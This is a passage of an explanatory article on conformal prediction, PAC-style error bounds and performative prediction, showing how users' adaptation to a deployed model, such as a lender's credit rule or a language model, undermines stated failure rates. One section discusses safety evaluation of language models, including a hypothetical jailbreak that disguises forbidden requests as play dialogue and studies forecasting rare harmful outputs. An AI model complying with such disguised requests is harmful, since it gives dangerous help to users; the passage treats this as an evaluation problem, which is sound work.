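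This response is closer to improvement than to gaming, since a better prompt produces a better image. By default, the programming interface of DALL-E 3, one of the image generators in the experiment, has the language model GPT-4 rewrite each prompt before the image is made, and participants did not know this. A guarantee for such a system would have to specify whether its inputs are the prompts people type or the prompts the image generator receives.

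### Has anyone measured sensitivity?

Sensitivity, L, measures how far the data move relative to how far the model moved. Estimating it requires at least two deployed models, a numerical distance between them, and the data that resulted from deploying each one. Camacho and Conover had only one formula. Cen and colleagues never changed the algorithm, so there is no change in the model by which to divide the gap of 5.3 ratings between their groups. The image experiment did compare models, but there is no obvious numerical distance between two commercial image generators.

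The Kenyan experiment meets all three requirements, because a rule that pays b cents per text is a model with the single parameter b. If nobody responds to higher pay by texting less, the Wasserstein distance between the text counts under two rates of pay equals the difference between their averages. Moving each person from their old count to their new one gives that average distance, and no other way of turning one distribution into the other gives a smaller average. The measured response of about 24.5 texts a week for each extra cent paid per text is therefore an estimate of L for this rule.

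For a rule with several features, the same cost model gives an L equal to the largest 1/c of any feature, as long as people are equally good at gaming and changing one behaviour doesn't affect the cost of changing another. A rule that uses both texts sent and calls made has an L of about 29, and dropping texts sent reduces it to about 2. The lender could apply the same calculation to its own features, because an applicant can clear a card balance in a day but cannot add years to a residence.

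*Dissecting Performative Prediction* reported a lack of measured distribution maps. The Kenyan study is at least a partial exception, although its participants were volunteers and most of its rules were simple payments. Björkegren and colleagues knew of no other work that had estimated, deployed and evaluated such a rule under real manipulation.

An estimate like this has limited use outside its setting. It depends on the units, so an L of 24.5 texts for each cent paid can't be compared with an L from a credit model until both are put on a common scale. It also assumes that the response grows in proportion to the payment, and it doesn't determine the total variation distance, which the coverage bound requires.

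Sensitivity also doesn't measure how unevenly people respond. Björkegren and colleagues show that if everyone has the same gaming ability, everyone's behaviour shifts by the same amount, and a decision-maker who anticipates the shift can subtract it without losing accuracy. But in their data, a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to game as a person at the 10th. A high text count could come from either someone who naturally texts a lot or someone skilled at gaming, and no single correction works for both. Two populations with the same average response, and so the same L, can reduce a prediction's accuracy by very different amounts.

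### From changed behaviour to a failed guarantee

None of these studies checked a stated failure rate before and after release. The Colombian records contain no independent measure of each family's poverty, so errors can't be counted. The music player made no predictions during the sessions. The Kenyan study measured prediction error, but average error and failure rate can change separately. If predictions for a few people become very wrong, the average error rises a lot while the number of people whose outcomes fall outside their prediction sets hardly changes. Small increases in error could also push many outcomes just outside their sets, raising the failure rate while hardly changing the average error.

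A researcher could run the missing test with the Kenyan design. Participants reported their income in a survey when they enrolled, so later changes in phone use could not affect their answers. The researcher could calibrate prediction sets on the control weeks, then count how often the sets missed the reported income in the weeks when participants saw the formula. This would test a guarantee only against gaming, because income recorded at enrolment would not reflect any later improvement.

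It would also cover only a short period. The Kenyan study ran for 27 weeks and its rules kept changing, and the music and image experiments lasted less than an hour. In Colombia, the response to one unchanged formula grew for about four years. An experiment that ends early could miss much of the response, even if people begin to adapt immediately.

Most theoretical papers simulate people's response, and simulated damage can be far larger than anything observed in the field. Björkegren and colleagues report both a simulation and a field experiment. In the simulation, which uses parameters chosen to illustrate a severe case, the squared error of a standard rule rises from 0.25 to about 4,200 once people respond. The square root of that error, which is the scale they use for the field experiment, grows about 130-fold. In the field experiment, in Nairobi, disclosing the formula reduced the performance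 of standard rules by 23 per cent. The two comparisons differ because participants who had not seen the formula already had a reason to game it, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

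## Conformal prediction and the assumption of exchangeability

The proof of a guarantee shows which premise users can break and how far the failure rate can then rise, even without field measurements of how often the guarantee fails after release. The proof for conformal prediction takes four lines, and only one of them depends on how people behave.

### From scores to a prediction set

Most applications use *split conformal prediction*, which keeps the data for calibration apart from the data for fitting the model. The lender's approval threshold was a special case. In a fuller version, the lender predicts whether an applicant will repay on time, repay late or default, and its model gives each answer a probability. The lender has n = 99 held-out applicants with known outcomes. It wants prediction sets that contain the true answer at least 90 per cent of the time, so the permitted miscoverage,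 α, is 0.1. It proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses a nonconformity score. Here the score of an answer is one minus the probability that the model gives it.
2. For each of the 99 applicants, it computes the score of the answer that turned out to be true.
3. It sorts these scores and takes the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest as its threshold q, where the brackets mean rounding up. Since 0.9 × 100 = 90, q is the 90th smallest score.
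4. For a new applicant, it scores all three answers and keeps every answer that scores at or below q.

If the 90th score is 0.85, the lender keeps each answer with a probability of at least 0.15. An applicant with probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 gets a set containing only "on time". One with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets all three answers, so the lender can't rule any out.

Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the coverage guarantee holds for any model and any score. A poor model produces large sets but does not reduce coverage below the target. Too little calibration data also produces large sets. With eight calibration applicants, the lender would need the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains every answer. The guarantee is then *vacuous*, meaning that it holds only because the sets exclude no answers.

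### The line of the proof that uses exchangeability

Let S₁ to S₉₉ be the calibration scores and S₁₀₀ the score of the new applicant's true answer, which the lender doesn't yet know. Assume that no two of these scores are equal.

1. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when S₁₀₀ ≤ q, because the lender keeps every answer that scores at or below q.
2. S₁₀₀ ≤ q exactly when S₁₀₀ ranks 90th or lower among all 100 scores, counting from the smallest. If S₁₀₀ is below the 90th calibration score, at most 89 scores are smaller than it. If it is above, at least 90 are.
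3. S₁₀₀ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. *This line uses exchangeability.* If every ordering of the 100 applicants is equally probable, the new one is no more likely than any other to have a given rank.
4. The probability of a rank of 90 or lower is therefore 90/100, which is the promised coverage.

For other values of n and α, the last line gives ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉/(n+1), which is never less than 1−α. When there are no ties, coverage exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1).

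*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) summarises the condition in the third line as the new case having "no special status amongst the calibration data". An applicant who arrives after release does have a special status, because she has had a chance to respond to the rule and the other 99 have not. The other lines are arithmetic and hold whatever she does.

The third line requires only that the scores be exchangeable, not the complete applications. Applicants can therefore change a great deal about themselves without affecting coverage, as long as the scores of the true answers keep the same distribution.

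### How much coverage is lost

Before release, 90 out of every 100 applicants would have been covered. Suppose that applicants' responses to the model push a fifth of those 90, or 18 people, past the threshold, and that none of the ten uncovered applicants becomes covered. Coverage then falls from 90 per cent to 72 per cent, and the failure rate rises from 10 per cent to 28 per cent.

The same count works in general. Give each case two scores for its true answer: s₀, the score it would have had without the users' response, and s₁, the score it has with the response. For a fixed threshold q,

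coverage lost = P(s₀ ≤ q < s₁) − P(s₁ ≤ q < s₀).

This equals the share of cases leaving minus the share entering. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) proves the identity by counting the crossings case by case. The identity is exact and assumes nothing about the direction in which scores move.

A change in a true answer's score doesn't affect coverage unless the score crosses the threshold q. If q is 0.85, a true answer whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.8 is still in the set. Crossings in opposite directions also cancel out. If the true answer leaves the set in eight cases out of 100 and enters it in eight others, coverage stays at 90 per cent even though 16 scores have crossed the threshold. Steady coverage is therefore weak evidence that users haven't adapted.

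In the example of the borrowed balances, the whole rise in the failure rate came from the 30 extra defaulters per 1,000, who were the cases that left. No cases entered. But the lender could not have calculated this from its records, because it never sees the score an applicant would have had without the rule.

An upper limit on the loss requires less information. For a fixed threshold, "the true answer scores at or below q" is an event. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions limits how far the probability of any event can change, including this one. The old distribution gives the event a probability of at least 1−α on average over calibration sets. It follows that

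coverage after the shift ≥ 1 − α − TV(old, new),

which is the bound of Mahrous and Di Pietro. Read in the other direction, a fall from 90 to 72 per cent implies a distance of at least 0.18.

The bound can be very loose, because total variation includes changes that have no effect on coverage. Suppose every applicant switches from the lender's website to its phone app, and each record includes which one the applicant used. No new record could have come from the old distribution, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows coverage to be zero. But if the model ignores this entry, every score is the same as before and coverage is still 90 per cent.

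*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* proves a bound that compares the distributions of the scores instead of the full records. The total variation distance between scores is never larger than the distance between full records, and it is often much smaller when records have many entries. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, the largest difference between two distributions in the share of scores at or below any one number. If all scores were whole numbers and each rose by half a point, the total variation distance would be 1, since no new score would equal an old one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would be the share of cases at the most common score.

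The lender could use such a bound to leave itself a margin. If it knew that the distance would not exceed 0.05, it could aim for 95 per cent coverage by using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. But at a distance of 0.1 it would have to aim for 100 per cent, which requires the 100th smallest score when there are only 99 scores, so the guarantee becomes vacuous. The limit on the distance would also have to hold for the new threshold, since applicants respond to whichever rule the lender releases.

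Even after release, when the lender has data from the new distribution, the total variation distance is hard to measure. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) states that estimating it is impractical without the densities of both distributions, and proposes other ways to measure the difference between them.

### Why more data from before release does not help

A larger calibration set makes the threshold more precise. For independent data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the variance of coverage between calibration sets as α(1−α)/(n+2), where n is the number of calibration cases and 1−α is the target coverage. This formula applies when (1−α)(n+1) is a whole number. At a target of 90 per cent, the standard deviation of coverage is 3.0 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and 0.3 points with 9,999.

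A larger calibration set makes coverage more precise only for the old distribution. As n grows, q approaches the 90th percentile of the old true answers' scores. In the example where a fifth of the covered cases leave, 72 per cent of the new true answers score at or below that percentile. A lender with 9,999 calibration cases would therefore get coverage very near 72 per cent, while one with 99 might draw a higher threshold by luck and do somewhat better.

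The theorem's probability bounds have the same limitation. With 1,000 calibration cases, the chance that coverage falls below 85 per cent is at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent, if nothing changes. Once users have adapted to the model, it is almost certain to fall below that level.

### Average coverage and group coverage

A lender that collects outcomes after release can check its average coverage, but the average may hide a large loss in one group. Suppose that a tenth of applicants are self-employed. After release, coverage in this group falls from 90 to 20 per cent, so four in five self-employed applicants have a prediction set that omits the true answer. Coverage for everyone else rises from 90 to 95 per cent. Average coverage is then 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 95 = 87.5 per cent. An auditor who sampled 500 cases would expect a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the shortfall of 2.5 points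 could plausibly be due to chance.

Calibrating each group separately gives a stronger guarantee. The lender sorts the scores of self-employed calibration applicants separately, takes a threshold from that list, and does the same for everyone else. The rank argument applies within each group, because exchangeable cases remain exchangeable after the lender selects those in one group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that each group then has at least the target coverage. Each group needs enough data, because at a 90 per cent target, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases gets an infinite threshold.

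Separate thresholds also protect the lender against one kind of adaptation, a change in the mix of applicants. If the lender had calibrated one threshold for first-time borrowers and another for everyone else, each to a 5 per cent failure rate, the growing share of first-time borrowers could not have raised the overall rate above 5 per cent. This protection fails if behaviour within a group changes, for example if first-time borrowers start clearing their cards with borrowed money, or if applicants can choose which group they appear to belong to.

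An auditor can use the same groups to look for losses, but a check by type of employment, for example, will not find a loss among recent movers if they are spread evenly across the types.

### Inputs, outcomes and scores

Users can break the exchangeability of scores by changing the inputs, how outcomes relate to inputs, or the score the model gives to the same question. Each change leaves different evidence, and a fix that works for one may be useless for another.

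When only the mix of inputs changes (a covariate shift), the lender can see the change in the applications themselves, before anyone has repaid or defaulted. It could then reweight its old records, as long as they include some applicants of every type that now applies.

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) describes gaming in which users change their inputs while their true outcomes stay fixed. Angelopoulos and colleagues name two main situations in which an organisation can estimate the weights it needs: either only the mix of inputs changes, or only the mix of outcomes changes and the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. The borrowed balances fit neither situation, because they change both the risk that goes with a given form and what a typical defaulter's form looks like.

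The relation between applications and repayment can change even when applicants submit the same applications. Mahrous and Di Pietro describe a bank in which receiving a loan itself changes the chance of repayment by an amount λ. Moving the credit threshold affects only applicants whose decision flips, so the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most λ times the share of applicants between the two thresholds. If λ is 0.1 and 5 per cent of applicants fall in between, the distance is at most 0.005, and a coverage guarantee calibrated under the old threshold loses at most half a percentage point. This is one of the few cases where a lender could estimate the bound in advance, but only because applicants do not alter their applications. The bank would also need to know λ, and it could learn the true outcomes only by waiting for repayments.

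The context around a question can change the score a language model gives the correct answer, even when the question and the correct answer stay the same. Hu and Su call this *score-mechanism shift*. They found that language models' coverage on multiple-choice questions fell from a calibrated 90 per cent to about 74 per cent when other agents agreed on a wrong answer.

The wording around a question can have a similar effect. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a threshold set on standard prompts, with a permitted error rate of 0.10. The error rate was 0.203 with a template that asked for explicit reasoning steps and 0.078 with one in formal academic language, so not every change of wording pushes the error rate above the permitted level. The researchers changed these templates, but users make comparable changes,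 as people in the image-generation experiment did when they wrote new prompts to suit a new model.

An operator can also cause the shift by changing the model's settings. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) keeps the tasks fixed and varies the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are, and its *quantization*, the rounding of its internal numbers to save memory. Across eight small language models and four datasets, tests that used the same settings for calibration and evaluation substantially overstated how reliable the models would be under other settings. An organisation that finds low coverage should therefore rule out its own changes before attributing it to user adaptation.

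A changed score counts as a separate category only if the organisation treats the question alone as the input. If the input includes all the surrounding text, the input itself has changed. Calling this an input change doesn't make it easier to repair, though, because an organisation that calibrated only on bare questions has no old records with the new surrounding text to give more weight.

### What guarantees for language models assume about prompts

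When a language model answers with a paragraph of text, nobody can list every paragraph it might have written. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, therefore remove doubtful claims from the answer until what remains is probably true. Their method splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. For every calibration prompt, it finds the lowest cutoff at which all the remaining claims are true. If an answer makes true claims with confidence 0.9 and 0.7, a false one with 0.6 and a true one with 0.4, the cutoff must be just above 0.6, which removes the last true claim along with the false one. These cutoffs serve as the nonconformity scores. With 99 calibration prompts and a target of 90 per cent, the 90th smallest becomes the cutoff for all future answers.

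Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. On short biographies, fewer than a third of the original answers were free of false claims. The method raised this share to about 80 per cent while keeping around half of the claims. Its proof uses the rank argument, which assumes that the calibration prompts and the next prompt are exchangeable.

Exchangeability is a demanding assumption for a system open to the public. The 50 biography prompts are a sample of one kind of request, and the guarantee is an average over requests of that kind. Users who find the system reliable on well-known people may start to ask about obscure ones, on whom the model makes more mistakes. Their prompts would then no longer be exchangeable with the calibration prompts, even though nobody is trying to exploit the system.

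Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested such filters on models that answer using reference documents. Across three benchmarks, the guarantee failed when the data shifted or distracting material was added, and they conclude that the calibration data must closely match the conditions of use. They also found that strict targets often led to empty answers. The usual measure counts an empty answer as factual, so a filter that deleted everything would score 100 per cent. They therefore report separately how many answers keep at least one claim and how many of those are free of errors.

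Calibrating by topic relaxes the exchangeability assumption a little. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) gives guarantees for groups of prompts, such as questions in different areas of medicine. These guarantees would still hold if only the popularity of the areas changed, but they could fail if people changed how they ask about any one area.

Other methods withhold the whole answer instead of parts of it. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, have a model answer the same prompt several times and count how many of the answers agree. If too few agree, the system replies that it doesn't know. To choose the required level of agreement, they look for the least strict level at which

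(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

on n calibration prompts. With 99 prompts and α = 0.1, the system may give at most nine wrong answers. Abstentions never count as errors. As with the factuality filter, the guarantee requires new prompts to be exchangeable with the calibration prompts.

A user who receives an answer may misread such a guarantee, because the permitted error rate is a share of all prompts, including those on which the system abstained. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, work out the difference for yes-or-no questions, where a system can accept only the prediction sets that contain a single answer. If 10 per cent of all sets miss the correct answer, 40 per cent contain both answers and none are empty, then all the errors fall among the other 60 per cent, and one accepted answer in six is wrong. Under the lender's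 rule, likewise, the 49 defaults before anyone adapted were 4.9 per cent of the 1,000 applications but 8.2 per cent of the 600 approved loans.

Abstention also gives users a reason to adapt, since they can reword a refused question and try again. Suppose a system answers 500 of 1,000 calibration questions, gets 50 of them wrong and abstains on the rest, for an error rate of 5 per cent across all 1,000. After release, users reword 200 of the 500 refused questions until the system answers, and 80 of those answers are wrong. Wrong answers then total 130 in 1,000 questions, or 13 per cent. Even if each reworded question counts as a new prompt and needed only one attempt, the error rate is 130 in 1,200, or 10.8 per cent, more than twice the rate in calibration.

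## Error-rate bounds from test and training samples

A conformal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets that an organisation might have collected. But an organisation that has already chosen its model usually wants an upper limit on how often that particular model will be wrong. A PAC-style bound gives such a limit, with a small probability δ that an unlucky sample makes it too low.

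### One fixed model and a held-out test

Suppose the lender has settled on its approval rule and has 1,000 trial-period records left that it didn't use to fit the model or set the threshold. The rule fails on 49 of them. Each record is like a toss of a coin whose chance of landing on "failure" is the rule's true failure rate. The lender doesn't know that rate, but it can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be given 49 failures in 1,000 tosses.

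*Hoeffding's inequality* gives a simple answer. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n test cases,

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the upper bound is 8.8 per cent. The margin does not depend on how many times the rule failed, so the bound is looser than necessary when failures are rare. The *exact binomial bound* uses the number of failures. It is the highest failure rate at which the chance of seeing 49 or fewer failures is still at least 5 per cent, which is 6.2 per cent here. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that researchers should switch to a test-set bound when reporting classification results.

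Both calculations are valid only if the test records are independent. If the 1,000 records were ten near-copies of each of 100 applications, the lender would in effect have only 100 observations. The last step, applying the failure rate from the test to future applicants, also requires that those applicants come from the same distribution as the test records.

After the hundred applicants cleared their cards with borrowed money, the failure rate was 7.9 per cent. This is above the binomial bound but below the Hoeffding bound, which still holds only because its margin for sampling error happens to be larger than the shift. With 10,000 test records and the same share of failures, the Hoeffding bound would be 6.1 per cent, and the failure rate would exceed it too.

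An organisation can also use such a calculation in reverse to choose a threshold that keeps an expected loss below a target with a stated probability. This method is called *risk control*.

### Three thousand prompts without a failure

The binomial bound has a short form when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives

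q = 1 − δ^(1/n),

which at 95 per cent confidence is close to 3/n. A language model that passes 3,000 prompts therefore has an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent, while Hoeffding's inequality would give 2.2 per cent. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) contains a real example. Its system translated written descriptions into a formal engineering language and ended without errors in all 604 test cases, for a bound of about 0.5 per cent. The paper restricts this figure to cases from the mixture of prompts and models that it tested.

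Users can quickly make such a restriction matter. Suppose a company takes its 3,000 test prompts from trial logs and finds no harmful answers. One kind of prompt, a forbidden request disguised as dialogue for a play, gets a harmful answer 20 per cent of the time, but only one trial prompt in 10,000 is of this kind, so there is about a 94 per cent chance that it causes no failure in the test. After release, users discover the disguise and share it, and such prompts grow to 2 per cent of traffic. Even if every other prompt gets a safe answer, the failure rate is then 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4 per cent, four times the bound.

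The upper bound was too low because the company tested on trial prompts, not because it tested too few. If it had taken 3,000 prompts from the traffic after release, it would have expected at least 12 failures, and the chance of seeing none would have been about six in a million. A test on 100,000 trial prompts might have found two failures for engineers to study, but the upper bound would then have been 0.006 per cent, even further below the later failure rate.

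Adding an allowance for the shift doesn't help much when the bound is this small. As with conformal coverage, the failure rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new prompts, which is about 0.02 in this example. A company that foresaw a shift of that size could promise a failure rate of at most 2.1 per cent, and nearly all of it would come from the company's assumption about users. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that shifts in deployment, whether deliberate or incidental, can make catastrophic failures much more common.

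A bound for a single prompt avoids the problem. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix one prompt, sample many answers to it and bound the probability of a harmful one. The randomness comes from the model's own sampling, which users can't affect, though the operator can by changing the temperature. In one example, the same model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. The bound covers only the exact prompt tested, so it no longer applies if a user changes a single word.

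### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

For a company that expects a billion prompts, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean a million failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst behaviour in a large deployment from a much smaller evaluation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each evaluation query, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced a harmful answer can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, so estimating this probability provides information that a count of failures would miss.

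Jones and colleagues then study how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They find that −log p(n) often follows a power law for large n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p(n) by about the same factor. For example, if p(100) is 10⁻⁶ and p(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, then −log₁₀ p(n) falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7 per cent. In practice, they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it.

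The same line forecasts how many queries will exceed a chosen level of risk and the chance that at least one answer in the deployment will show the behaviour. Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, among other tasks. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent of forecasts were too low. The estimate is therefore often good, but it lacks the stated confidence level of a binomial bound.

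The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries, and the simulated attackers in the misuse experiments do not adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it as they learn what it can do. They suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or a small beta test, but note that a beta test does not account for changes over time.

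The forecast can fail even when users don't change. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested it on toxic prompts from real users, which they split at random into evaluation and deployment sets. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven language models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050.

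One cause they analyse is prompts too rare to appear in the evaluation but common enough to appear in deployment. If one prompt in a hundred million breaks a model, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion in deployment will include about a hundred. The fitted line then describes only ordinary prompts. Adaptation makes this worse, because users who find a prompt that breaks the model will repeat it.

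Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make forecasts about it more accurate. In an artificial task where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They note that their training doesn't require the two sets of prompts to share a distribution. But to prepare for users who have adapted to the model, a developer would need examples of what those users will write.

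*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts on a random split of 7,725 prompts, but these consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries. If the researchers split the paraphrases individually, almost every query in the deployment set also had a version in the evaluation set. Such a test could show little about prompts that users invent after release.

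### Every model in a class at once

The held-out test bounds and the conformal guarantee no longer hold if the lender tries many models on the same records and keeps the best. A bound remains valid after this search if it holds for every candidate at once. With N candidates, the lender divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among them, and the Hoeffding margin becomes √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n). If the lender chooses among the 101 thresholds from 0 to 100, the margin with 1,000 records rises from 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

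Most classes contain infinitely many models, so N is infinite and this formula is useless. But many of those models make identical decisions on any given group of applicants. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how many different patterns of decisions a class can produce. A class *shatters* a group of applicants if, for every way of dividing them into approved and refused, it contains a model that makes that division. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the class can shatter.

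The class of rules that approve everyone above some score can approve or refuse any one applicant, so it shatters a group of one. It can't shatter a group of two, because no threshold approves the lower scorer while refusing the higher one. Its VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds. Rules that divide applicants by a straight line on a plot of two features have a VC dimension of 3. In general, rules that compare a weighted sum of k features with a threshold have a VC dimension of k + 1.

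The larger the VC dimension, the more easily a class can fit accidents of the sample. In one standard form of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in a class of VC dimension d satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √(2d · ln(en/d) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where e is about 2.718 and n is at least d. If the lender's model is a weighted sum of its four features, d is 5. With 1,000 training records, the two added terms come to 29 percentage points, and with 100,000 they come to 3.7. A neural network with more adjustable weights than training examples usually has a VC dimension so large that the bound exceeds 100 per cent, which makes it vacuous. Developers of language models therefore rely mostly on held-out tests.

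The bound covers every model in the class, but only on the distribution that produced the training records. If deploying f leads to the distribution D(f), a lender choosing between models f and g needs to know the error of f on D(f) and the error of g on D(g), and its old records come from neither distribution. For users who best-respond, *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* defines a strategic VC dimension that accounts for their responses to the model.

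If a lender knows how people will respond to its model, records from before they respond can be enough to estimate the model's error afterward. In *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) show how to do this when predictions change the probability of an outcome by a known linear rule. They also prove that any class of models that is learnable in the usual sense remains learnable in this setting.

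For example, repaying a loan might strain a borrower's finances, so that approval raises the chance of default from p to p + a(1 − p). Suppose the lender approves 600 of every 1,000 applicants, and 49 of those 600 would default at the rates seen before release. If a is 0.05, about 28 of the other 551 default as well, and the failure rate is 7.7 per cent of all applicants. If the lender knows only that a is between 0 and 0.1, the rate could be anywhere from 4.9 to 10.4 per cent, and more records from before release would not narrow the range.

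Kirev and colleagues prove that this kind of uncertainty puts a lower bound on the error. Suppose the lender knows the rule's parameters only to within intervals whose lengths add up to ε. Then every learning method faces some situations in which, at least half the time, the chosen model's error exceeds the best achievable error by at least ε/4, however large the sample. If ε is 0.2, that gap is at least 5 percentage points.

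### When the response is unknown but limited

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) allow people to respond to predictions in any form, provided that the response has limited sensitivity and only a limited share of people change. An organisation shows predictions to a sample of n people from a larger population, and at most m of them then change in some recorded way. Rodemann and colleagues call m/n the *performative response rate*. The organisation may retrain on the changed records and repeat the process. It wants to bound the *generalisation gap*, the model's error in the population minus its error in the sample.

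If only the sample reacts, and does so once, their bound has roughly the form

gap ≤ sampling term + C · D · √(m/n),

where D is the largest possible distance between two records and C is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. The square root comes from the version of the Wasserstein distance that they use in their examples. More data reduce the sampling term, but if a fixed share of people respond, m grows in step with n and the response term stays the same.

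The proof also requires a smooth loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, meaning it curves upwards from a single minimum. This generally rules out neural networks. Rodemann and colleagues defend the requirement by pointing out that an organisation chooses its own loss and model, so it can verify that they meet the requirement, but it does not control how people respond.

They describe the result as a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. For example, a job centre might use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who receives training. It wants the training to help people find work, but each person who finds work early leaves a record that no longer resembles those of people the centre has not yet reached. If four times as many people change, the response term doubles. The trade-off concerns the bound, so the model's actual error might stay the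 same or even fall, but the job centre can't count on that unless it knows more about how people change.

When the population also reacts to the predictions, the worst case is that the sample and the population respond in opposite ways. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 per cent of people before anyone reacts, and its predictions can change the outcomes of 5 per cent. In the sample, those 5 per cent might all make wrong predictions come true, which would lower the observed error to 5 per cent. In the population, they might all make correct predictions false, which would raise the error to 15 per cent. Rodemann and colleagues call this an "empirical echo chamber". They give the example of a navigation app whose test users in San Francisco follow its predictions faithfully, while drivers in the wider Bay Area do the opposite.

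Such a reversal is unlikely if the test users are a random sample and everyone responds as the test users did. But a trial can also mislead because it is small. A side road that the app predicts will be clear stays clear when a few hundred test drivers take it, but jams when every driver in the region does.

### The bound for German job seekers

Rodemann and colleagues calculated the bound for 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Fourteen days later, 1,816 of them, or 3.0 per cent, had changed in at least one recorded feature. The researchers treated these changes as responses to a model that predicts whether people will stay unemployed. They calculated, with 95 per cent confidence, that the retrained model's generalisation gap is at most about 0.3 nats. Sampling error accounts for about 0.02 nats of this bound and the response for 0.29.

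A *nat* is a unit of logistic loss. A forecast that gave probability q to what happened has a loss of −ln q nats, so always forecasting 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69. A gap of 0.3 is large by comparison, because a model with a loss of 0.5 in the sample could have a loss of 0.8 in the population, which is worse than always forecasting 50 per cent. The bound rules this out only if the sample loss is below about 0.39.

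Even that would be a low standard, because if 90 per cent of people were still unemployed after two weeks, a forecast of 90 per cent for everyone would have a loss of only 0.33. The bound limits the number of mistakes even more loosely. Each forecast on the wrong side of 50 per cent has a loss of at least 0.69, so an extra 0.3 nats allows up to 43 more mistakes per 100 forecasts.

The figure of 0.3 also appears to be too low. The paper's formula multiplies both terms by the constant C, which is 2.24 in this example, but the appendix's calculation omits C from the response term. With C restored and the appendix's other values unchanged, the response term alone is about 0.9 nats, more than the loss from always forecasting 50 per cent.

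Rodemann and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, since an application would require records of past predictions. Without those records, the 1,816 changes could be ordinary drift. The calculation also assumes that only the sample reacts. They used a partly simulated group of 41,585 people for the case where the population reacts too, and the constants in their appendix give a bound above 1.7 nats however few people receive training. A bound this loose is not enough for a job centre to rely on a model safely. The centre could still use the formula to compare plans, for example to calculate how much the response term would grow if it trained more people.

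### Why the first fit has the tightest bound

The initial model has one advantage over every retrained version, which is that its training records come from the population before anyone reacted. Retraining on a sample that has reacted adds a term for how far the sample may have moved. After T rounds, this term is proportional to

1 + r + r² + … + r^(T−1), with r = L(1 + A),

where L is the sensitivity and A is the most that the fitted model can move when the data move by one unit. If r is 0.5, the sum is 1 after one round and 1.75 after three, and it never reaches 2. If r is 1.5, it is 4.75 after three rounds and 8.1 after four. For the initial fit the whole term is zero, although its bound still includes an allowance for how the population will react on release.

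This makes the initial fit the easiest model to give a guarantee for, but not necessarily the most accurate. A retrained model may be more accurate after release because it has learned from people who responded to predictions. These assumptions aren't enough to prove that it will be, because the population might respond differently from the sample.

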